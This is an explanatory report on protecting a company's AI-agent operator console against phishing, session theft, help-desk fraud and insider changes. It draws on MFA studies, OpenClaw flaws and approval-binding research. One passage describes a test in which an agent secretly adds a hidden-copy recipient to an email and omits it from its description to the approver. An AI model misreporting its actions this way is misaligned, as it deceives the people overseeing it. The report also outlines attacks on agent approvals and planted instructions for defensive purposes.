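Criminals were running attacks of this kind in autumn 2026, using AI products as bait. The Hacker News' *Fake ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude Ad Portals Capture Credentials and MFA Codes* (2026) describes a campaign investigated by Oleg Zaytsev and Ofek Ronen of the security firm Island. The campaign's websites posed as tools for buying advertisements on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other AI services. One site appeared on 16 September, a little over a week after Meta launched the AI agent it imitated.

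Each site had a "Connect" button that seemed to open a new browser window with a login form from Google or from Okta, a company that runs logins for other businesses. The window, including its address bar, was a picture inside the fake page, so anyone who checked the address before typing a password would have seen the correct one.

An attacker followed each login live and chose what the victim saw next. The page could ask the victim to re-enter the password, enter a texted or app code, approve a prompt or match a number. The attacker could also reject a code the victim had typed to get a fresh one. Number matching offers little protection here because the attacker enters the stolen password on the real site, sees the number and shows it to the victim, who types it into the phone as usual.

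The list of commands that Zaytsev gave The Hacker News includes none for security keys. The fake address bar would not have helped against a security key, because the browser takes the origin from its own connection, not from what the page displays.

The campaign targeted Google, Meta, TikTok and Okta accounts, and the report does not mention agent consoles. But many companies use Google or Okta as a single login for all their internal systems. If the wholesaler's console is one of these systems, an attacker who steals Dana's login can control the agents, whereas a marketing colleague's stolen login would only be a nuisance.

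### Cloudflare and Twilio in 2022

The closest thing to a real test of Dana's two logins was a July 2022 attack on Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. In under a minute, at least 76 employees received text messages linking to a copy of the company's Okta login page (Cloudflare, 2022). The attacker had registered the page's web address less than 40 minutes earlier, too recently for Cloudflare's monitoring to catch it. The page sent each password to the attacker through the messaging service Telegram, then asked for an app code.

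Three Cloudflare employees typed their passwords into a fake login page. Cloudflare had given every employee a security key and does not use app codes, so the three had no code to give away. The attacker tried their passwords on the real login page but could not log in without a key. Around the same time, very similar phishing messages reached employees of Twilio, which sells communications software. They believed they had to change their passwords, according to ITPro's *Cloudflare scuppers Twilio-like cyber attack with hardware keys*, and the attack succeeded.

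The comparison between Cloudflare and Twilio does not cleanly isolate the effect of the second factor. Cloudflare does not say what second factor Twilio used, and Cloudflare also had web filters and a security team that worked around the clock. Its article also advertises several of its own products.

Cloudflare's login records show attempts that used the correct password but failed because the second factor was missing. The filters and training had already failed in those cases, leaving only the security keys to block the login. Cloudflare also reported that it had seen no successful phishing since it introduced the keys.

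### How often does a second factor work?

Two large studies measured the benefit, one by Google with New York University and the other by Microsoft. Both are several years old.

Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, studied what happened when Google asked for extra proof after a suspicious login. They took accounts that attackers were known to have targeted between February and May 2018 and checked whether Google had demanded extra proof and whether the attacker had provided it. The data covered 300,000 attempts by automated bots, 50,867 by phishers and 453 in targeted attacks on 214 accounts.

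| Extra proof | Bots blocked | Phishing attempts blocked | Targeted attempts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a backup email address | 73% | 10% | Not given here |
| Texted code | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on a phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |

The bot results in the last two rows come from Google's own summary, quoted in *How Effective Is Basic Account Hygiene at Preventing Hijacking?* (2019).

Texted codes blocked 96% of phishing attempts even though a fake page can relay them, probably because many phishers in 2018 collected passwords first and tried them later. Relaying a code only works while the victim is at the fake page. Only about a fifth of the 400,000 phished accounts in the original sample had any new login activity during the study. The 96% therefore depended on the habits of phishers in 2018 as much as on the strength of texted codes.

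The targeted attacks are more relevant to Dana, and almost a quarter of those attempts got past a texted code. The figure is rough because the 453 attempts were spread over several kinds of challenge. Doerfler and colleagues recommended security keys for people at high risk.

Microsoft's study, *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023), covered work accounts, which are closer to operator console accounts. It looked at accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample and found 1,525 compromised accounts with MFA and 15,195 without it.

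These were only the break-ins that Microsoft had reviewed, so the researchers had to estimate the total. They borrowed a method from epidemiology, where it helps to estimate how many people use illegal drugs when few admit to it. From a random sample of all accounts, they estimated what fraction of the total their reviewed cases represented. This was about 2.6% for accounts with MFA and 0.2% for accounts without. Dividing by these fractions gives the totals:

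with MFA: 1,525 / 0.026 ≈ 59,000 compromised accounts, or 0.0079% of all accounts with MFA

without MFA: 15,195 / 0.0021 ≈ 7.1 million, or 1.0071% of all accounts without it

reduction in risk: 1 − 0.0079 / 1.0071 = 99.2%

The paper also reports that more than 99.99% of accounts with MFA stayed secure, but so did about 99% of accounts without it. The relative compromise rate is more informative, as accounts without MFA were compromised about 127 times as often.

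Some of that difference is probably not due to MFA. An organisation that requires MFA is also more likely to update its software, close old accounts and train its staff, and the study cannot separate the effect of these habits from that of MFA. If the habits alone made the accounts ten times safer, MFA would account for a factor of about 13 instead of 127, and would reduce the risk by 92%. That is still a large benefit, but it means roughly ten times as many break-ins as the headline figure implies.

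A second analysis in the same paper largely avoids this problem. Meyer and colleagues took 128,000 accounts whose passwords had leaked and found 7,861 that had MFA and that an attacker had tried to log in to with the leaked password. All of these attackers had the right password, so the organisation's other precautions matter less. MFA stopped 98.6% of these attackers.

Texted codes failed in 1.66% of these cases, app codes in 0.99% and app notifications in 0.97%. The paper describes texted codes as 40.8% less effective, which is misleading because both methods stopped over 98% of attacks, although the app's failure rate was about 41% lower. A 1.44% failure rate among 7,861 accounts is only about 113 failures, too few to rank the methods with much confidence. The comparison leaves out security keys.

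### Would an agent console see the same benefit?

A code or a prompt as the second factor would probably protect a console for AI agents less well than it protected the accounts in these studies. Neither study covered such consoles, and both consist mostly of attacks on ordinary accounts, where an attacker who meets resistance can move on to another account. Someone who wants the wholesaler's bank payments can target only Dana and Luis, and will spend more time on each.

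Attackers have also changed their methods. Google's data come from 2018 and Microsoft's from 2022. In 2026, Island's researchers found a tool that let one person guide a victim through any of the common codes and prompts. The more organisations adopt codes, the more criminals gain from learning to relay them, so the older figures probably overstate how well codes work now.

A break-in at a console also does more harm than one at an ordinary account. In a study, one compromised account counts as one failure whether it holds personal photos or the instructions for 40 agents. A method that fails once in a hundred serious attempts may therefore be acceptable for a mailbox but not for a console.

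Passkeys and security keys stop phishing relays because the signature covers the site's address, which a relay cannot change. This argument does not depend on these percentages. Cloudflare's experience supports it, though that is one company and one campaign. A security key cannot help if the intruder takes the session token after login or persuades the help desk to register a new key.

### Which NIST level suits a console?

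NIST sorts logins into three authentication assurance levels, or AALs. NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* sets out the requirements.

| | AAL1 | AAL2 | AAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof required | One factor is enough | Two factors | Two factors, one of them a cryptographic key that nobody can copy off its device |
| Example | A password | A password and an app code | A security key with a PIN |
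| Resists phishing | Not required | The service must offer an option that does | Required |
| Longest session | 30 days (recommended) | 24 hours (recommended) | 12 hours (required) |
| Longest idle time | No limit required | 1 hour (recommended) | 15 minutes (recommended) |

AAL1 is clearly too weak for a console that can change what agents do. Under AAL2, the console must offer Dana a phishing-resistant option, but she can keep using her app codes, so the first version of the fake-console story could happen at a console that meets every AAL2 requirement. NIST requires US federal agencies to make their own staff use phishing-resistant logins, and the wholesaler should copy that rule whichever level it adopts.

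AAL3 is more trouble, and with that rule in place, its main difference is that it excludes synced passkeys, which a phone or password manager copies to the owner's other devices through a cloud account. Synced passkeys are convenient and resist phishing as well as any others. But an attacker who takes over Dana's cloud account may be able to get a copy of her passkey, so the console's security depends on the security of that account. AAL3 therefore requires the private key to stay in one piece of protected hardware.

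AAL3 also requires a deliberate action at every login, such as pressing a button on the key, which makes it harder for malicious software on Dana's laptop to use the key without her knowledge. The shorter sessions also help in some cases. In the earlier example, an intruder got Dana's session at six in the evening. If she had left the console idle since half past five, a 15-minute idle limit would have closed the session before then. The idle limit would not stop an intruder who copied the token while she was working and kept the session active. Only the 12-hour limit would end that session, and the wholesaler's agents handle 9,600 invoices in that time.

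AAL3 is the better choice for anyone who can edit instructions, permissions, stored secrets or approval rules. Only two people at the wholesaler have that access, and they need a few small devices. Short sessions also disrupt work less than usual here, because the agents keep running when Dana's session ends, although she can't approve payments until she touches the key again.

The bookkeeper can only look up payments, so she does not need the same treatment. A synced passkey at AAL2 would protect her account well. She should get stronger protection if she is ever allowed to edit an agent, even a minor one, given how far a single edit permission reached on Google's agent platform.

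A company with hundreds of operators might reasonably start with synced passkeys for everyone and give hardware keys first to those with the widest permissions. Replacing app codes with any kind of passkey removes the risk of relay phishing, and upgrading from a synced passkey to a hardware key then removes a narrower risk.

### Lost keys and locked-out operators

Every extra login check will sometimes lock out a legitimate user. *How Effective Is Basic Account Hygiene at Preventing Hijacking?* cites an experiment in which 38% of Google users did not have their phone with them when asked for it, and 34% could not remember their backup email address. Doerfler and colleagues studied 1.2 million challenges to legitimate Google users and found that 52% of users failed to sign in, but 97% got into their accounts within a short time, about the same share as with passwords alone.

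These were members of the public who were asked an unexpected question. Dana uses her security key every morning and would notice within a day if she had lost it, so her failure rate should be far lower. But a lockout can do more harm at a console than in a personal email account, where an hour's wait matters little. If billing-07 starts paying the wrong accounts while Dana's key is at home and Luis is on a flight, nobody can stop the agents.

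An attacker could also lock the operators out on purpose. NIST requires systems to disable a login method after too many consecutive failures, normally at most 100. Someone who knows both operators' usernames could use up their attempts and leave no one in charge of the console. NIST suggests making this harder with measures such as increasingly long waits between attempts or a test to keep out bots. A passkey with no password step before it is less exposed to this attack because there is no password to guess.

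The simplest precaution is for Dana and Luis each to register two security keys, one for daily use and a spare kept in the office safe. Printed one-time recovery codes are cheaper, but NIST does not count them as phishing-resistant, and a phisher can use a fake page to steal one as easily as an app code. The spare keys also need an occasional test. Otherwise, the wholesaler may not discover that Luis never registered his spare until he needs it to stop 40 agents.

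## What can an attacker still use when the login is strong?

A strong login protects a console only when and where the console requires it, which leaves an attacker several easier targets than the security key itself. After a user logs in with her security key in the morning, her browser presents a session token for the rest of the day. A script that runs overnight presents a stored key, because nobody is there to touch a security key. If a user loses her security key, a help desk may let her back in after a phone call. A new browser may get access through a separate pairing step.

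### Stolen session tokens

A session token is usually a bearer token, which means the console accepts it from anyone who presents it. Most websites keep it in a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores and sends with every request.

Attackers often get a copy of the session token by infecting the operator's computer. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) describes malware such as LummaC2, which reads tokens from the browser's files and memory or waits for the user to log in and takes the new ones. Criminals then trade the stolen tokens. According to the paper, software alone cannot reliably prevent this theft on any operating system. A flawed page can also leak a token without any malware, as OpenClaw's control page did in CVE-2026-25253.

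The extortion group BlackFile used copied tokens on a large scale in early 2026. *Welcome to BlackFile* (Larsen, McLellan et al., 2026) reports that the group phoned employees, tricked them into logging in on fake pages, and kept their session cookies. Its scripts then used some of these cookies to read documents directly from the victims' Microsoft storage. One script took more than a million files. Microsoft's logs often recorded stolen files as "accessed" rather than "downloaded", so a security team that watched only for downloads could miss the theft.

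Security keys would have kept BlackFile's fake pages from producing those sessions, but they would not have stopped LummaC2, which takes the token after a genuine login.

The simplest defence is to make tokens expire sooner. This helps less at an agent console than elsewhere, because an instruction the attacker has changed stays in effect after the token expires.

### Tying a session to one device

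A better defence makes the copy useless on another computer. Google's version is called Device Bound Session Credentials.

1. When Dana logs in, her browser creates a pair of cryptographic keys in the laptop's security chip. The private key cannot leave the chip.
2. The console stores the public key and gives the browser a cookie that expires soon.
3. To get the next cookie, the browser has to prove that it still has the private key, which it does with a signature from the chip.
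4. The console checks the signature with the public key and issues a new cookie.

With Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), a thief can use a stolen cookie until it expires but cannot renew it. Ackerman and colleagues report a significant reduction in session theft but give no figures. Chrome on Windows gained the feature in spring 2026, and Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced in May that it was on by default for users of Google Workspace, the company's office software.

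Each website has to add support for this protection on its own servers, so Dana and Luis depend on the company that makes their console. Using Chrome is not enough. Single sign-on leaves another gap, because Google is still working on extending the binding from the login provider to the sites people reach through it. Dana's Google session could be tied to her laptop while her console session remains an ordinary bearer token.

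Apps and command-line tools can use a related method called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which the internet standard RFC 9449 defined in 2023. The login server ties an access token to the tool's public key. For each request, the tool uses the matching private key to sign a statement containing the request's type and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The server receiving the request rejects it if the signature is missing or doesn't match. A recorded signature is of little use to an attacker because it covers one type of request to one address at about one time. But RFC 9449 does not require the tool to keep the private key in a security chip. If the key is in an ordinary file, malware can copy it along with the token.

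Neither method stops an attacker who controls Dana's laptop. Malware there can send commands through her browser without stealing the token. The console still receives the right token from the right machine, and the chip signs as usual. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026) claims only that stolen cookies become much harder to use on other devices. With DPoP, malware can also have the tool sign requests dated in the future and send them later from elsewhere, unless the server requires a fresh random value in each signature.

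Binding still makes the attack harder, because the laptop must be on and online, and its security software may detect the attack. A computer that Dana uses only for the console, with no email or general browsing, would be less likely to be infected.

### Keys for scripts and service accounts

A program can usually make the same changes as Dana by sending requests to the interface behind the console. To allow this, the wholesaler might create an administrator API key, a long secret that a script includes with each request, or a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. Neither can touch a security key or answer a prompt. A console that demanded MFA for every request would break the scripts, so these routes normally have no second factor. (The keys that agents use to reach the bank or the ledger are a separate matter, which a later section covers.)

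In OpenClaw, a program that presents the gateway's shared token or password gets every operator right, including changing settings, approving actions and pairing new devices. The program can ask for narrower rights, but the request has no effect when it uses a shared secret. A script that only needs to send the agent a question therefore has full operator rights. OpenClaw advises owners to share the secret only with people they trust, and to run separate gateways for groups that should not have access to each other's agents.

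Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* describes an attack on browser extensions in which attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to get around MFA and insert malicious code through the automated systems that publish software. OAuth is a standard that lets one program act in another on a user's behalf. Google responded with an extra check on extension uploads. The attack did not involve AI agents, but one malicious update reaches everyone who has the extension, much as one altered instruction reaches all 40 of the wholesaler's agents.

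Attackers consistently target such accounts, according to Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026). Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, explains that companies have few alarms for these accounts, rarely know what normal activity on them looks like, and often give them wide permissions.

Suppose the wholesaler has a script that backs up the agents' settings every night. Its key should be able to read the settings but not change them, and it should work only from the backup server's network address. Someone should be responsible for the key. Mandiant also recommends keeping such keys in a secrets manager, a system built to store them, and out of program code and configuration files. Workload identity federation is better still, because the cloud provider confirms the script's identity and issues a short-lived token for each run, so there is no permanent key to steal.

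The wholesaler also needs an alert whenever anyone creates an API key, because an intruder with Dana's session can create one in a few seconds and keep using it after the session ends.

### Telephone calls and account recovery

A company needs a way to readmit people who lose their keys, and an attacker who can talk their way through that procedure does not need to defeat the login. FBI and CISA (2025) report that members of the criminal group Scattered Spider posed as employees and persuaded help desks to reset passwords and move MFA to a device the attackers controlled. After such a reset, the attacker passes the MFA check with a device that the company has registered.

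Okta found that, from August 2025, another group called help desks to get into payroll systems (Diallo, *Help desks targeted in social engineering campaign targeting HR applications*, 2025). The group took over accounts and then changed payroll data. The wholesaler has the same weakness, because its agents pay whatever bank account its records list for a supplier.

Other attackers call the employee and pose as the help desk. BlackFile's callers often called employees on their personal phones, which company security tools do not cover, and said they had to switch to passkeys or update their MFA. While the victim entered codes on a fake page, the attackers logged in to the real account and immediately registered their own MFA device. The supposed change also gave the victim an innocent explanation for any security alert that followed.

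Attackers have made this pretext more elaborate. In Bordjiba's *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* (2026), Okta describes a fake passkey setup that asks the victim to save a "recovery key" made of ordinary words and then confirm the last word. The key has no real function, but it probably keeps the victim busy while the attacker registers a passkey in the victim's real account. Microsoft then sends a genuine email about the new passkey, as the victim expects. Okta had not directly observed a Microsoft account takeover with this kit.

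A group that Okta has tracked since June 2026 calls an employee, starts the company's real "forgot password" procedure during the call, and talks the employee into approving it. The group does not appear to need a fake page. A passkey's check of the website address does not stop this attack, because the employee approves a genuine request.

These calls continued through the year. In August, SiliconANGLE's *Blackstone, KKR and CME targeted in vishing wave tied to BlackFile crew* (2026) reported that the crew had moved on to private equity, law and financial firms, although none of the firms named in the phishing addresses had confirmed a breach. In September, *IT help-desk vishing tricks executives into handing over Microsoft 365 access* (Markovic, 2026) described attackers who logged in through residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. Larsen and colleagues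 had advised companies to look for logins from commercial VPNs and hosting providers, but that check would miss logins that seem to come from a home.

None of these reports mentions an agent console, though a console behind single sign-on would be exposed to the same calls.

Mandiant advises help desk staff to call the employee back on a number already on file, get separate approval from the employee's manager, and hold a live video call in which the employee holds up a government ID. Staff should not rely on an employee number or a manager's name, since attackers already have such details from earlier breaches. Mandiant also says administrators should have no self-service password reset. Mandiant presents the video check as a temporary measure for periods of high risk, and software that changes a face during a live call makes it less reliable.

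The wholesaler has only two operators, so it can use a simpler rule. Neither gets a new login method unless both are in the same room. This would be a nuisance if Luis lost his key while travelling, but Dana could run the console until he returned. The rule should be in place before the wholesaler replaces app codes with security keys, because a call about "your new passkey" is most convincing during a real changeover. Both operators should get notices of new login methods, because a caller may have persuaded Dana to ignore hers.

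### Paired devices in OpenClaw

When the owner approves a new browser, a step OpenClaw calls pairing, that browser can receive its own device token. An attacker who obtains a device token no longer needs the shared token, as the flaw CVE-2026-53817 showed.

The gateway automatically pairs browsers running on its own computer. In affected versions, someone on another machine could fake the information the gateway used to decide whether a connection was local.

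1. The attacker gets temporary access to the pairing page, for example as a contractor who knows the shared token.
2. The attacker's browser pretends to be on the gateway's computer, and the gateway issues it a device token with administrator rights.
3. The contract ends, and the owner replaces the shared token.
4. The device token still works, and will keep working until the owner removes the paired device.

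According to OpenClaw's own advisory, reprinted in Corgea's *OpenClaw*, the attacker needed some existing access, and the flaw did not open consoles to strangers on the internet. Version 2026.5.22 fixed it. The public record, OSV's *Control UI Locality Spoofing in Device Pairing* (2026), rates its severity 8.7 out of 10. Arawa's *Control UI Locality Spoofing in Device Pairing* (2026), an assessment made the next day, lists no known exploitation. The underlying mistake resembles the one that exposed OpenClaw consoles in January.

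Several other OpenClaw flaws in 2026 let access continue after an attempt to revoke it. Replacing the shared token did not disconnect open sessions, according to OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026). Nor did replacing a device token, which the maintainers called a "post-compromise revocation gap" in Positive Technologies' *Gateway device.token.rotate does not terminate active WebSocket sessions after credential rotation* (2026). They rated it low severity. GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) describes another flaw, in which a running gateway could accept the old token until someone restarted it. In June, GitLab also listed a flaw that let a device's surviving session restore rights the owner had revoked.

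An attacker needed earlier access to use any of these flaws, so it is fair to rate them below a flaw that lets a stranger in. But the flaws mattered when an owner thought someone had already got in and revoked tokens in response.

### A setting that turned pairing off

One setting, allowInsecureAuth, turned pairing off. It existed because browsers block certain cryptographic functions on unencrypted pages, and the control page needed those functions to identify the device.

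OpenClaw's advisory, reprinted in GCVE's *OpenClaw has an opt-in insecure Control UI auth over plaintext HTTP* (2026), covers owners who enabled the insecure authentication setting and exposed the gateway over an unencrypted connection. An attacker with a leaked or intercepted token could get privileged access from an unapproved device. The advisory rates the severity moderate because the owner had to choose an insecure setup and the attacker still needed the token. However, an older copy of OpenClaw's *Control UI* warned that the setting disabled device checks "even on HTTPS", so an owner who later added encryption but left the setting on would still have had only the token for protection.

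Version 2026.2.21 fixed the flaw, so the setting no longer bypasses pairing. OpenClaw kept a separate emergency setting that did, but later made it inactive too. It could do this because the control page now does its own cryptography, which removed owners' main reason for turning the check off. The connection still needs encryption, because anyone who can watch an unencrypted connection can read the shared token.

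### What to revoke after Dana's laptop is compromised

Security software finds token-stealing malware on Dana's laptop, where it may have been for days. Changing her password would leave most of the intruder's possible access in place.

| What the intruder may have | Does a new password end it? | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's password | Yes, unless she types the new one on the infected laptop | A new password set on a clean computer |
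| A copy of her session token | Only if the console closes open sessions when a password changes | Closing all her sessions |
| A login method registered in her name | No | Removing that method |
| An administrator API key | No | Revoking the key |
| The token of a paired device | No | Removing the device |
| The bank key stored in the console | No | Having the bank block the key |
| A sentence added to the agents' instructions | No | Restoring a reviewed version |

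Luis responds from a clean computer. He has to shut the intruder out before he puts new secrets into the console, or the intruder can read them.

1. Luis pauses all 40 agents, checks that work already under way has stopped, and asks the bank to block the payment key. At 800 invoices an hour, every minute of delay lets about 13 more through.
2. He disconnects Dana's laptop from the network, which stops the attacker from working through her browser. He does not wipe it, because it may show when the break-in began.
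3. He suspends Dana's account and blocks password resets and new login methods for everyone, as Mandiant recommends. Otherwise the intruder could register another device while he works.
4. He closes Dana's sessions at the single sign-on provider and then in the console. In the opposite order, a session at the provider could open a new one in the console. He also cancels any OAuth permissions she has granted.
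5. He removes unfamiliar users, login methods and paired devices, and revokes every API key that Dana created or could read.
6. He replaces any shared tokens, restarts the console's server if the company runs it, and checks that the old tokens no longer work.
7. He installs a new bank key and replaces the other keys that the agents use.
8. He compares the agents, their instructions and their approval rules with the last reviewed version, restores anything that has changed, and checks the payments made since the infection. Then he restarts the agents.

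OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* recommends a similar order, in which the owner contains the break-in, replaces the secrets and then reviews the logs and settings. Its list of secrets to replace covers the gateway, remote clients and outside services but leaves out paired devices. An owner who followed only that list could miss a device token that an attacker obtained through CVE-2026-53817.

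Dana can keep her security keys, because malware cannot copy the private keys inside them. She needs a rebuilt laptop and a new password. Before Luis reactivates her account, he should check that it lists only the two security keys she owns.

The wholesaler will pay some suppliers a few hours late. The delay will be shorter if Luis already has a list of every API key and paired device, along with who uses each. Without that list, he will spend the afternoon working out whether an unfamiliar key belongs to the intruder or to the nightly backup.

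## Which console actions need a fresh login or a second person?

An operator should have to log in again and get a second person's agreement before giving agents more power, exporting a secret or switching off logs. Reading records should need neither, and pausing the agents should be easy. If the console never required another login, anyone with a copied session token would have the operator's full powers for the rest of the day. But people would learn to touch their security keys without reading the prompt if one appeared at every click.

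### Sorting actions by harm and reversibility

Whether an action needs a fresh login or a second person depends on how much damage an intruder could do with it and whether the company could undo that damage. Changing a setting back may not be enough to undo it. An administrator can delete a false sentence about bank details in seconds, but can't call back the payments the agents made while it was there.

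Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a payment-control product from their company, ChainIT, that works similarly. It sorts payments into three risk tiers by factors such as the amount, the payee's history and whether the payment is reversible, and applies stricter checks to higher tiers. The wholesaler's console could sort actions like this:

| Action | Harm if an intruder does it | Can the company undo it? | Proof to demand |
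|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing payments and settings | The intruder learns which systems the agents can reach | No, but the harm is limited | The ordinary login |
| Routine edits, such as rescheduling a batch or lowering a spending limit | Late work | Yes | The ordinary login, with a notice to the other operator |
| Editing instructions, widening permissions, raising limits or loosening approval rules | Trusted agents pay the intruder | The setting yes, the payments often not | A fresh login and a second person |
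| Adding an operator, a login method or an API key | Access that outlasts the session | Yes, if someone notices | A fresh login and a second person |
| Exporting a stored secret | The key works outside the console | Only by replacing the key | Preferably no export at all; otherwise a fresh login and a second person |
| Switching off logs | Missing evidence | No | A fresh login and a second person |
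| Deleting agents | Lost files and settings | Often not | A fresh login and a second person |
| Pausing agents | Late payments | Yes | Any operator's open session, or a separate stop control |
| Restarting agents after an emergency stop | The damage resumes | Partly | A fresh login and a second person |

Whether a change needs a fresh login or a second person should depend on whether it tightens or loosens a control, as well as on which control it affects. Suppose an agent's payments above $5,000 need Dana's approval. If she lowers that threshold to $1,000, the worst result is a queue of payments waiting for her. If she raises it to $50,000, payments between $5,000 and $50,000 go through without her approval, so the console should require a fresh login or a second person's approval for that change.

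Instructions are the hardest setting to classify because a console cannot reliably distinguish a corrected spelling from a new payment rule. The safe choice is to put every edit to the shared instructions in the strict group. This adds little work if the wholesaler edits them a few times a month.

The wholesaler has only two operators, though, so a strict rule blocks all such changes whenever Luis is on holiday. It could name a third person, perhaps its finance director, who can approve changes but not write them.

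### How a console asks for a fresh login

Step-up authentication requires fresh or stronger proof of identity before a sensitive action in a session that is already open. *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (RFC 9470; Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) defines a standard way to do this. For example, if Dana logged in at nine in the morning and tries to widen billing-07's permissions at three in the afternoon, the console could require a new login first.

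1. Her browser sends the change to the console with her access token.
2. The console finds that her login is six hours old and refuses the change. Its reply contains two requirements. One, acr_values, lists the kinds of login it will accept. The other, max_age, sets the longest allowed time in seconds since she last proved who she was.
3. The browser takes Dana to the login server and passes on both requirements.
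4. Dana touches her security key and enters her PIN. The login server issues a new token that records how and when she logged in.
5. The browser sends the change again, this time with the new token.
6. The console checks the recorded method and time, then saves the change.

In the earlier break-in, an intruder had Dana's session at six in the evening. With this rule, the intruder would have reached the third step and then needed the security key in Dana's bag. Renewing the session token would not have helped, because renewal doesn't change the recorded login time.

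RFC 9470 leaves each service to decide which requests need a fresh login. It also notes that if an app uses a strong, short-lived token for routine work too, users will face frequent login prompts. The app may do better to keep the old token for ordinary requests and use the new one only where the service requires it.

### Products that ask again

Some administrative products already require MFA for individual operations. In Trend Micro's security console, administrators can require it for changing API keys, user roles and login providers, for opening a remote session on a computer, and for approving pending actions. Nirmata's *Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA) for Sensitive Operations* lists fewer operations for its cloud policy console, namely removing API keys, deleting sets of policies and approving policy exceptions. These checks are on by default, but the list does not include creating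 an API key, which an intruder with a stolen session would want to do.

Both products use codes from an authenticator app, which an attacker could capture on a fake page and relay to the real console. In Trend Micro's console, one successful check also covers every sensitive operation for the next 15 minutes. This lets an operator make several changes without entering another code, but malware that waits for the operator to enter a code could also make changes during that time.

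Trend Micro does not require MFA for actions in playbooks, its automated response routines, when the playbooks start automatically. But administrators can require MFA for creating or editing a playbook, so the check happens when someone decides what the routine will do. The same arrangement suits AI agents. The wholesaler can thoroughly check each change to billing-07's instructions and let most of its payments go through without a check.

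### Tying an approval to one change

A fresh login shows that an operator is present, but it does not record what they agreed to. Malware on the operator's laptop could wait for them to log in again to change a schedule, then use the new token to widen an agent's permissions. To prevent this, the console has to tie the operator's approval to one exact change.

European payment rules have for years required the approval code for an online payment to be specific to the amount and payee shown on the screen, so changing either makes the code invalid. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) applied the same idea to AI agents by building ASU, a system that puts a gateway on a separate machine between the agent and the services it uses.

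1. The agent asks to do something, such as send an email.
2. The gateway turns the request into a standard description that lists the action, every recipient and all the other details. It stores the description and calculates its hash, which changes if any detail does.
3. The gateway sends an approval card to the user's phone. Its own code writes the card from the stored description.
4. The user approves, and a passkey on the phone signs a challenge that contains the hash.
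5. The gateway checks the signature, marks the approval as used and carries out the stored description.

As a formula:

challenge = hash(version label, hash of the action, approval number, random value, hash of any standing permission)

The random value and the approval number make each challenge unique. If the agent later submits different details, the hashes don't match and the action doesn't run. If it presents the same approval twice, the gateway detects the reuse.

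Kodathala and colleagues tested four attacks that happen after a user approves an action: changing the details, reusing the approval, extending it to a new recipient, and swapping the file it refers to. All four succeeded every time when the approval covered a whole session, and none succeeded against ASU. That result follows almost directly from the design, so their audit of existing software is more informative. In eight approval mechanisms from common agent frameworks, they could measure whether an approval was limited to what the user had approved. Three passed, one passed in part and four failed. OpenAI's Agents SDK rejected altered details, while LangGraph used whatever details were in the saved run when it resumed.

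The same method would work for console changes. Luis would approve the exact text of version 48 of the instructions, and the agents would load only that version.

### What the approver sees

The approver also needs an accurate description of the action, or they may approve the wrong one. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' tests, a user asks an agent to email a report to the boss. The agent adds a hidden copy to an attacker's address and leaves this out of its description. Fifteen AI models acting as approvers all approved the request when they read the agent's description, and all refused it when they read the card written by the gateway.

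Across all the attacks, the AI models caught 30% when shown the agent's descriptions and 98% when shown the cards. They also refused 16% of the harmless requests shown on cards, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. The study had no human approvers.

The card can fail if it also includes the agent's own explanation. For a simulated approver who trusted the agent's words, attacks succeeded 54% of the time with or without the card. Removing the explanation from the card cut the rate to 5%. Luis should therefore see the sentence Dana added to the instructions beside the old text, because her summary, "clearer wording on suppliers", might not be honest.

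Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, note that a hardware store protects an agent's signing key from theft but can't tell an operator's real request from one that an attacker planted in a document. They add software that compares each request with what the operator committed to beforehand and asks a person if there was no commitment. *Agent Authenticator* (November 2026) is a design intended to have a named person approve every credential and every high-risk action with a passkey, possibly on a different device from the agent. In both designs the person still depends on a screen, because an ordinary security key or passkey signs the challenge without displaying it.

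An intruder who knows about the $5,000 approval threshold can also get around it by splitting $20,000 into five payments of $4,000. To prevent this, ASU asks again after five actions or $200 within ten minutes. Those limits wouldn't work for the wholesaler, whose agents handle about 133 invoices in ten minutes. A weekly limit on the total paid to any newly added bank account would catch the five payments without stopping the other payments.

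### A second person against a dishonest operator

Dana herself could divert payments, because she has the key, the PIN and the authority to use them. With two-person approval, her change takes effect only if Luis agrees, so she would have to deceive or recruit him. The rule must also cover adding operators, or Dana could create an account for an imaginary colleague and use it to approve her own change.

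xAI's chatbot Grok shows what can happen when one person can change an AI system's instructions. In February 2025 users found that its standing instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". The employee thought it would help, in his account. xAI reversed it once users pointed it out, and Babuschkin took this as a sign that the system was working as it should.

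The change that made Grok talk about South Africa followed in May, this time despite a review process. xAI promised to add checks so that employees could not change the instructions without review, to publish the instructions, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. VentureBeat noted that xAI did not say who had made the change or how it got past the review.

The February case is a reason to require a second person, since the employee apparently meant well and a colleague might have objected. The May case shows that a rule is not enough if people can change the instructions by another route. At the wholesaler, the software that runs the agents should reject any version of the instructions that lacks both operators' approvals. An employee who could write directly to the database then could not give the agents new instructions unless they could also alter the software that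 checks the approvals.

Babuschkin's confidence in public scrutiny does not carry over to the wholesaler, where Luis's review may be the only one that billing-07's instructions get.

### When every approver sees the same false screen

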